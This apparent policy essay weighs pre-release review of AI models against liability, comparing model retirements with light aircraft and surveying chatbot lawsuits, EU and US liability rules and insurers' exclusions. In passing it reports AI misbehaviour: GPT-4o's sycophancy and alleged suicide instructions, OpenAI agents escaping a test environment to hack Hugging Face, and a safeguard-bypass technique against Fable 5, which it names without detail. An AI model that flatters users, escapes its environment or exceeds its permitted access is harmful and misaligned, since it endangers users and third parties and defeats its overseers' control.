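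These short lives depend partly on how quickly new models arrive. Anthropic says it retires old models to free computing capacity for new ones. If a regulator delayed a new model, the developer would have less reason to withdraw the old one, so requiring approval could keep old models in use longer, as it does in aviation. The June 2026 withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was too short to test this properly. Anthropic retired Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 on June 15, as announced in April, three days after disabling its two newest models. It still had Opus 4.8, which was newer than the two it retired.

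### The dispute over GPT-4o

Customers sometimes object to losing an old model even when a better one is ready. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users liked GPT-4o's warm manner and complained, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. GPT-4o was also more sycophantic than GPT-5, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5 scored about a third as high for sycophancy. In this respect the users who complained were asking for the less safe model, and some may have liked it because it was sycophantic.

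In November 2025, OpenAI gave developers about three months to stop using one version of GPT-4o, a model VentureBeat called a "fan-favorite." On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT, and it did so on February 13, according to AI CERTs. OpenAI said only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day, which at ChatGPT's size probably meant hundreds of thousands of people. Developers can use other versions until January 14, 2027, eleven months after OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT.

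When buyers preferred the Cessna 172 to its intended successor, Cessna dropped its plan to replace the 172. OpenAI also kept GPT-4o available when users preferred it to its successor, but only temporarily. OpenAI had to pay to run GPT-4o for as long as anyone used it, whereas an airplane's owner pays for its upkeep.

Anthropic considers users' attachment to old models a drawback of retiring them. It has begun interviewing models before retiring them and publishing guidance for users who are losing a model they value. It has also promised to preserve the weights of old models and hopes to make the models available to the public again. If it does, some users will be able to go back to models with weaker safeguards.

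### Models that nobody can withdraw

In June 2026, a few days after Anthropic had to disable Fable 5, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and promoted it by pointing to the permanence of open-weight models. According to Fortune (2026), the company posted that frontier intelligence should not be "subject to withdrawal by a handful of rules". It released the model under the MIT license, which lets anyone copy, change or sell it.

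An old open-weight model can remain available while its use falls. GLM-5.1 is one example. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) measured its June traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to hundreds of models, in tokens, the fragments of words that a model processes. GLM-5.1 had been handling about 63 billion tokens a day. Its traffic jumped to 345 billion on June 17, as Z.ai made the weights of its successor, GLM-5.2, public, then fell to 67 billion two days later. From June 22 it settled at about 30 billion a day, half its usual level, while GLM-5.2 handled about 300 billion. That left GLM-5.1 with about a tenth of the two models' combined traffic.

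Models turn over this quickly because switching is easy. The owner of an old Cessna needs about a million dollars to buy a new Cirrus, but a developer who sends requests through OpenRouter can often change models by editing a line of code. These figures leave out people who run downloaded models on their own computers, some of whom have reasons to keep the model they have. A business may have built and tested a product around one model, and someone who has removed a model's safeguards may not want to replace it. Nobody seems to have measured how long downloaded models stay in use.

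### What users did when Fable 5 disappeared

During the withdrawal of Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic kept its other models running, including Opus 4.8, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. According to Claude Marketplaces, software that requested Fable 5 by name got an error, while people who opened a new session got their default model or Opus 4.8. Some users therefore moved to an older model automatically.

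*Quantitative Analysis* also has weekly figures for OpenRouter.

| Week in June 2026 | All traffic, trillion tokens | Anthropic's share | Anthropic's traffic, trillion tokens | Share of Z.ai's GLM models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 8 | 24 | 19.1% | 4.6 | 0% |
| 9 to 15 (Fable 5 released, then withdrawn) | 29 | 20.7% | 6.0 | 0% |
| 16 to 22 | 32 | 17.7% | 5.7 | 4.7% |
| 23 to 29 | 32 | 17.6% | 5.6 | 6.7% |

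*Anthropic's traffic in the first and third weeks is calculated from its share.*

The article concludes that GLM took most of the share that Anthropic lost. It puts GLM's share at zero in early June, but its own daily figures for GLM-5.1 come to nearly 2 percent of traffic, so the rise was smaller than the table suggests. The Standard's *A new inexpensive Chinese AI model is catching up* reports that some experts also thought the curbs on Anthropic and the delay to GPT-5.6 had fueled demand for GLM-5.2. But Z.ai launched a cheap new model in the same week, and it would have gained users anyway. Anthropic's traffic in the last week was about a fifth higher than in the week before it released Fable 5, and most of its customers on OpenRouter seem to have stayed with its older models.

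OpenRouter's customers are not typical either, since Chinese models had already overtaken American ones there before GLM-5.2 appeared, according to Fortune. Ramp, which handles payments for American businesses, has better data on them. Its *Cracks in the AI Thesis* reports that 43.5 percent of US businesses paid Anthropic in July 2026, up 1.1 points from June. *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users* (Hammond, 2026) found that the withdrawal cut Anthropic's revenue growth in June but that growth then recovered.

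When Fable 5 came back, most businesses still did not use it. More than two months after its release, it accounted for about 11 percent of what companies in Ramp's data spent on Anthropic's models. Opus 4.8 led in July with 28.0 percent, followed by the older Sonnet 4.6 with 8.3 percent, according to Ramp figures quoted by Willison. Analysts told Hammond that Fable 5 was expensive and that older models could do most of the work businesses needed. Price kept customers on older models, as it keeps pilots in old airplanes, but only until a better model came out at a lower price. The cheaper Opus 5 launched in late July and overtook Fable 5 in spending within about a month.

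It is harder to tell whether the withdrawal made anyone safer. Officials had cited a technique for getting around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow, had found only minor, already known flaws, and produced behavior that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, would also produce (Tom's Hardware gives both accounts). If Anthropic was right, the order removed little danger. It may also have led some users to switch to GLM-5.2, whose safeguards anyone with a copy can remove. Nobody has published a comparison of how often users were harmed or caused harm with Fable 5 and with the models they used instead.

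### How much of a model's life a review would take

If a model would have been in service for *L* months and a review delays its release by *d* months without moving its retirement date, the model loses *d/L* of its time in service.

| Service life without a review | Lost to a 30-day review | Lost to a six-month review |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months (Claude Opus 4.1) | 8% | 50% |
| 16 months (GPT-5) | 6% | 38% |
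| 29 months (GPT-4o, second version) | 3% | 21% |

The Cirrus SR20 was approved four years after its unveiling. That is about an eighth of the 32 years since the unveiling, and Cirrus would have needed some of that time for development anyway. By this measure, a 30-day review would take up a smaller share of an AI model's life than certification did of the SR20's, and a six-month review would take up a share two to four times as large as certification did. Individual airplanes also keep flying for decades after production ends, which makes the share for aircraft smaller still.

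But if every model had to wait, its successors would wait too, and each model might stay on sale as long as before. Users would then always be *d* months behind, which matters more the faster models improve. Anthropic released five Opus models between February 5 and September 22, 2026, one every 57 days on average. At that pace, a 30-day wait would leave users about half a version behind, and a six-month wait about three versions.

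If a six-month review had been in force throughout 2026, starting on the day each model actually came out, the newest Opus model on sale on December 5 would have been Opus 4.8 instead of Opus 5.5, and Fable 5 would have been four days from its first release. GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released broadly in July, and both of the Astra models that broke into Zero Energy would still have been under review.

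A review can be much shorter than six months if the tests already exist. According to Constantin, the AI Security Institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13. The model was released on November 17, according to endoflife.date, a community-run list of software releases, and the institute published its results on December 1. Building the test took far longer than running it, and the first models to solve Zero Energy did so as soon as the institute tested them on it. A regulator that wanted to finish reviews in 30 days would have to keep designing harder tests before it knew which models would need them.

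### Why delay can also prevent harm

A new four-seat airplane does the same job as an old one, so if it is safer, each year of delay leads to more deaths. A new AI model can usually do its predecessor's jobs, but it also has new abilities. OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had scored 98 percent on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and had helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. It had also scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a hacking test. The same release gave customers both the useful mathematical ability and the dangerous hacking ability.

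The effect of a delay can be written as a sum. Let *A* be the harm per year that the new model would prevent, whether by doing old jobs more safely or by doing new ones, such as finding security flaws before attackers do. Let *B* be the harm per year that its new abilities would cause. If *d* is the length of the delay in years, then:

harm avoided by the delay = d × (B − A)

For a safer airplane of the usual kind, *B* is close to zero and delay only does harm. For an AI model, delay can either reduce or increase harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *A* is 40 and *B* is 60. A six-month delay then avoids 10 units of harm. But if a competitor already sells a model with the same dangerous abilities, attackers can use that one, so holding back the new model prevents much less harm. *B* might then be only 10, and the same delay would cause 15 units of harm.

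Anthropic was in effect making the second argument when it pointed to GPT-5.5. The argument gets stronger as open-weight models catch up. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said in June that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 was about as good as GPT-5.5 and only slightly behind Opus 4.8. If he was right, holding back a model no more capable than Opus 4.8 would achieve very little, because anyone could already download a close substitute. Holding back a much more capable model would achieve more, until open-weight models caught up.

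Critics of approval focus on *A*. Out of Control argues that any judgment of safety should count the benefits that delay postpones, such as faster diagnosis and better security for hospitals. It also accepts that people who defend computer systems should get powerful new tools early. If they do, a short delay can be worth more than the formula implies, because they can use the time to fix flaws, which lowers *B* by the time the model comes out. Delay has no similar benefit for light aircraft, since nobody needs time to prepare for a safer airplane.

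A developer can also release a model while holding back one of its abilities. When Fable 5 returned in July, it automatically passed some coding and debugging requests to Opus 4.8, according to *Quantitative Analysis*. The older model served as the safeguard because it was less capable.

The case for delay also depends on whether a mistake can be undone. A developer can withdraw a hosted model quickly, as Anthropic did when it disabled Fable 5 on the day it received the government's order. A regulator can therefore let people use a hosted model and step in if something goes wrong, provided that someone notices in time and the first accident is not a catastrophe. Review is worth more for open-weight models because misuse of their new abilities can only be prevented before release, even though these models are usually less capable than the best hosted ones.

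## Lawsuits, insurance and liability limits for AI developers

People harmed by an AI model can sue its developer, much as crash victims can sue an aircraft maker. By December 2026, OpenAI faced dozens of private suits, as well as cases brought by ten state attorneys general. None had reached a verdict, and courts had not settled which liability rules apply to a chatbot.

### The chatbot injury cases

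In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. A federal judge in Florida let her strict liability and negligence claims go ahead in 2025, then refused to let the company appeal early. Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that Character.AI, its two founders and Google settled Garcia's case and four others in January 2026. No appeals court reviewed the judge's ruling.

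The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025. They allege that GPT-4o gave him explicit instructions for suicide, according to 860 AM The Answer's *CA, Delaware attorneys general concerned about OpenAI*. A California court grouped the case with eleven others in February 2026. The plaintiffs say that OpenAI rushed ChatGPT to market without testing how its sycophancy would affect vulnerable users.

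OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT that same month, but the group of cases kept growing and had reached 33 by December, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Not all of the newest suits are about GPT-4o. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old whose conversations about suicide took place in March and April 2026, after the removal.

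### Whether a chatbot is a product

Strict liability traditionally covers products, not services. OpenAI's court filings call ChatGPT a "software-based service", according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI makes the same argument in Florida, where victims of a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University have sued it (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).

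The judge in Garcia's case treated the chatbot as a product because her claims attacked particular design features. Courts have split over whether social media platforms are products. In 2023 a California judge dismissed a design claim against Facebook, finding Facebook more like a service than a product, while a federal judge in the same state asked whether each disputed feature was a product.

If OpenAI wins this argument, the families can still sue for negligence, but they will have to prove that the company was careless. Such claims can succeed. In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*.

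Whether ChatGPT counts as a product may also determine what evidence a jury sees. In strict liability cases, California lets juries hear about improvements made after an injury, so plaintiffs could use the less sycophantic GPT-5 to argue that a safer design was possible. GPT-5 came out four months after Adam Raine died, so his parents would still have to show that OpenAI could have built something like it earlier.

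Comparing whole models may be plaintiffs' best way to prove a defect, because nobody can trace a chatbot's sentence to a particular design decision the way an engineer can point to the missing spar support in a V-tail Bonanza. The National Law Review article quotes Amodei admitting in 2025 that developers do not know precisely why a model produces the words it does.

Developers have two further defenses. Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protects its users' right to receive a chatbot's speech. The judge let the company raise the argument but would not yet accept that the output was protected speech. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields websites from liability for what other people post, fits chatbots poorly because the company's own system writes the text.

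### Suits over AI agents that escaped

In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and then withheld details.

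Bonta relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, a claim against conduct that endangers a whole community. Neither depends on whether an AI model is a product. The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). The state also asks for $2,500 per violation, or about $200,000 if each of 80 incidents counted once, so the court order matters far more than the fine. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found, and that it has published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

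The hacking happened while OpenAI was testing models, and according to the complaint, the company deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards at that stage. A rule that only required approval before release would not have prevented the hacking. *Certified Safe* proposes that regulators review a model before training, which might have prevented it.

Florida sued OpenAI in June, with counts that include strict liability and negligence (PPC Land (2026)), and eight more states sued in October. The October suits mainly accuse the company of making safety promises, especially to parents, that it did not keep (Bernard and Hendrix (2026), *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Iowa added a separate count over the testing of autonomous agents.

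In November, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX together. Their complaint, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), lists incidents such as a false report to the Philadelphia police. The groups are seeking a court order instead of damages. The Unfair Competition Law requires private plaintiffs, but not the attorney general, to show that they have lost money or property. Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* doubted that anyone could sue to stop a catastrophe before it happened.

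### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, counts software as a product, including AI systems and software accessed over the internet. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Injured people do not have to prove carelessness. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect when the technology makes proof excessively difficult.

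The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to private property and loss of private data. Companies cannot claim compensation under it, so Hugging Face could not have used it. Member states can no longer cap a producer's total liability, which the 1985 directive allowed.

Under the old directive, a producer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market. The new directive removes that defense for defects caused by software updates, or by the lack of an update needed for safety, if the producer still controls the software. A developer that leaves a known jailbreak unpatched therefore faces a liability risk that the maker of an unchanged airplane does not.

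Claims expire ten years after the producer places the product on the market, or after 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. The 1994 US aircraft law allows 18 years. A substantial modification starts a new period. If a developer releases a model in March 2027 and an update in 2029 creates a hazard the developer did not foresee in its original risk assessment, claims over the original model would expire in March 2037. Claims over the modified model would expire in 2039, or in 2054 for injuries that were slow to appear. Another company that makes such a change and sells the result becomes liable as its manufacturer.

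Under the new directive, a product is not defective merely because a better one has since come out. This addresses the aircraft makers' fear that a safer model would be used as evidence that its predecessor was defective. But products already on the market when the new rules take effect stay under the 1985 directive, whose coverage of software was disputed. So a model released in November 2026 exposes its developer to less liability than one released a month later, until the developer substantially modifies it. Huber saw the same kind of advantage in old products, though this one will not last long if developers keep retiring models within two years.

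In early 2025 the EU dropped the AI Liability Directive, a companion law on fault-based claims (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, *Catastrophic Liability*, 2025).

### US bills to extend or limit liability

Congress has considered bills that pull in opposite directions, and so have the states.

| Measure | What it would do | What a developer must do to earn protection | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
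| AI LEAD Act (US Senate, September 2025) | Treat AI systems as products and let people sue over bad design, poor warnings or broken warranties | Offers no protection | Not passed |
| RISE Act (US Senate, June 2025) | Shield developers when professionals such as doctors or lawyers use their tools for clients | Publish the model's specification and test information, document known failures, and update both within 30 days | Not passed |
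| California SB 813 (2025) | Give developers a defense in injury suits | Get the model certified by a private body that the state has approved | Stalled in 2025 |
| Illinois SB 3444 (2026) | Shield developers from liability for disasters | Publish safety reports, and not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly | Does not appear to have passed |
| Texas Responsible AI Governance Act | Give companies a defense against state penalties | Follow a recognized risk framework, or find the violation through their own testing | In force since January 2026 |

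The two Senate bills, the RISE Act and the AI LEAD Act, will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first. The RISE Act would not affect consumers' suits over chatbots, while the AI LEAD Act would make them easier to win.

The RISE Act resembles a long-standing rule for prescription drugs, under which a maker that properly warns the doctor has usually done its duty to the patient. The Act's liability protection for developers depends on professionals being able to judge the tool's output, which gets harder as models outperform the people checking them.

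The Illinois bill, which OpenAI supported, would protect developers from liability in cases with at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage, where victims would need the most money. In return, it mainly requires documents that developers write themselves. California's bill made protection conditional on outside certification, so the value of that protection would have depended on the quality of the certifiers. The 1994 aircraft law required almost nothing of manufacturers beyond honesty with the FAA.

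Since January 2026, California has also barred defendants from avoiding liability by arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

Voluntary standards can affect liability without any new law. Kierans and colleagues point out that US courts judge negligence by what is reasonable, not only by what is customary. In 1932 a court held a tugboat operator at fault for lacking a working radio receiver, although most tugs had none, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. A developer that skips a cheap test recommended in a federal framework could be found negligent for the same reason.

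### Insurers step back

The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from business policies, though AIG said it had no plans yet to use its exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the US industry, released optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026.

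Insurers worry most about a single AI failure that leads to many claims. An executive at the broker Aon told a newspaper that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a model failure that caused losses for thousands of customers at once. Insurers withdrew from light aircraft in the 1980s even though aircraft accidents are mostly independent of each other.

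These exclusions first affect ordinary businesses that use AI, rather than the developers. A clinic or an accounting firm may find that its policy no longer covers a chatbot's mistake, and the new EU rules would not stop a client from suing it. The largest developers can pay claims themselves, as Cessna and Beech did. OpenAI had reportedly arranged up to $300 million of cover by October 2025, although one person familiar with the policy put the figure much lower, and OpenAI and Anthropic had considered setting aside investors' money for lawsuits.

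Some specialist insurers have instead started to cover AI losses. In 2025, Armilla began selling cover through Lloyd's of London for losses when an AI system performs worse than expected. A start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company ties its policies to audits against its own safety standard. If such policies spread, insurers could reward safer models with lower premiums.

### Which developers face a long liability tail

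Unlike Cessna, the developer of a hosted model can stop its liability for the model from growing by retiring it. People injured while the model was running can still sue, as the GPT-4o cases show.

An AI model's output can stay in use after the model is retired. If a hospital still runs faulty code that the model wrote, patients could be injured years later. It is unclear whether they could sue the model's developer, and the firm that shipped the code would be easier to sue.

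Open-weight models are much more like old airplanes than hosted models are, because nobody can withdraw published weights. A developer exposed to liability for the EU's full ten years would bear that risk for 7.5 times the 16 months that a typical hosted model stays in service. But an open-weight model may lose many of its users once a successor appears, so most of the risk may come early.

In practice, several things shorten this tail. The EU directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, which would protect a university but perhaps not a company that gives weights away to win customers for paid services. Someone who removes a model's safeguards and sells the result becomes liable as a manufacturer, and the original developer can blame the change. Victims might answer that the model was defective from the start because anyone could remove its safeguards.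 No court seems to have decided this question. It is also difficult to sue a developer in another country and collect damages. For these reasons, the companies exposed to claims for longest may be among the hardest to hold liable.

### What happened when suppliers withdrew from medical implants

Liability can also reach the companies that supply a product's maker. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) studies this in medical implants. In the 1980s a small company, Vitek, made jaw implants coated with Teflon from DuPont. The implants failed, Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, and patients sued DuPont. DuPont won nearly all the cases but spent tens of millions of dollars defending them, over a material worth a few cents per implant. Suits over silicone breast implants frightened other suppliers at about the same time, and the largest suppliers stopped or restricted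 sales for permanent implants.

Galasso and Luo compared patents on implants with patents on other medical devices before and after the suppliers pulled back from the implant market. They left out the kinds of implant at the center of the lawsuits because demand for those would have fallen anyway. Patenting of the remaining implants dropped by about a third relative to other devices. Patenting of the polymers themselves did not fall significantly, because implants were a tiny part of the suppliers' business. In 1998, Congress protected suppliers of implant materials from most lawsuits.

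Patents measure the amount of invention, not its safety, so the study cannot show that patients were worse off. It does show that a supplier's decision to leave a market depends on how its sales there compare with its legal risk. AI developers are among cloud companies' biggest customers, so those companies are unlikely to leave AI over legal risk, even though Google was a defendant in Garcia's case and Microsoft is one in the coordinated ChatGPT cases (MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026)).

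A large model developer is a better match for DuPont when a start-up builds its model into a therapy app or a medical device. The developer might earn a few thousand dollars a year from that customer and face a suit for millions if a patient dies. It could forbid such uses, and patients would then lose specialized products that might be safer than a general chatbot.

### Liability as a substitute for approval

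Steven Shavell set out the standard comparison in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Liability works better when companies know more about their risks than regulators do. It also costs less to run, because courts act only when harm occurs. Regulation works better when a company could not pay for the harm it might cause, or when victims are unlikely to sue successfully.

AI developers know far more about their models than any agency does, which favors liability. Liability also imposes no wait before release and applies to old and new models alike. A developer of hosted models has few claims over old models to pass on in the price of new ones, so liability should entrench old AI models less than it did old airplanes.

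Lawsuits are a slow way to correct unsafe products. It took decades of lawsuits to get Beech's V-tail corrected. Garcia's case settled after 15 months, about as long as a typical AI model stays in service, and OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o before any jury heard the Raine case. A verdict can still lead a developer to change its next model if it expects to be sued over that one too.

A more serious objection is that some harms are too large for a developer to compensate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that skipping a safety measure creates a 1 percent chance of an accident costing $100 million and a 0.01 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm is $101 million, nearly all of it from the catastrophe. If the developer could pay at most $50 billion before going bankrupt, its expected liability is only $6 million, so it would have no financial reason to spend $20 million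 on a measure that removed both risks.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that courts add punitive damages in smaller accidents that could have been much worse. Developers would then pay in advance for catastrophes too large for them to compensate. In the example, the missing $95 million of expected liability would have to come from an accident with a 1 percent chance of happening, so the punitive award would be $9.5 billion, or 95 times the actual damage. The US Supreme Court has said that awards above nine times the damage will rarely be constitutional, so Weil's plan would probably need legislation. It would also require a jury to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never occurred, the same difficulty that Carpenter and Ezell found with approval regulation.

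Kierans and colleagues cite nuclear power, where a 1957 law caps liability for an accident at the insurance available to the industry. They propose certification by a federal body, with a cap on liability as an incentive for developers to join. They also argue that documentation rules in aviation software helped innovation by reducing uncertainty about liability. FAA approval gave light-aircraft makers no such benefit.

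A cap would weaken the incentive further. With a cap of $16 billion, roughly the nuclear liability cap, the developer in the example would expect to pay $2.6 million instead of $6 million, and certification would have to provide nearly all the protection against catastrophe.

Weil also suggests requiring developers to carry insurance, so that an insurer with money at stake would check their models. A requirement of $10 billion would be more than 30 times the coverage that OpenAI reportedly had in 2025. Developers could not release models unless insurers became willing to sell that much coverage, and even then each model would need an insurer's approval before release.
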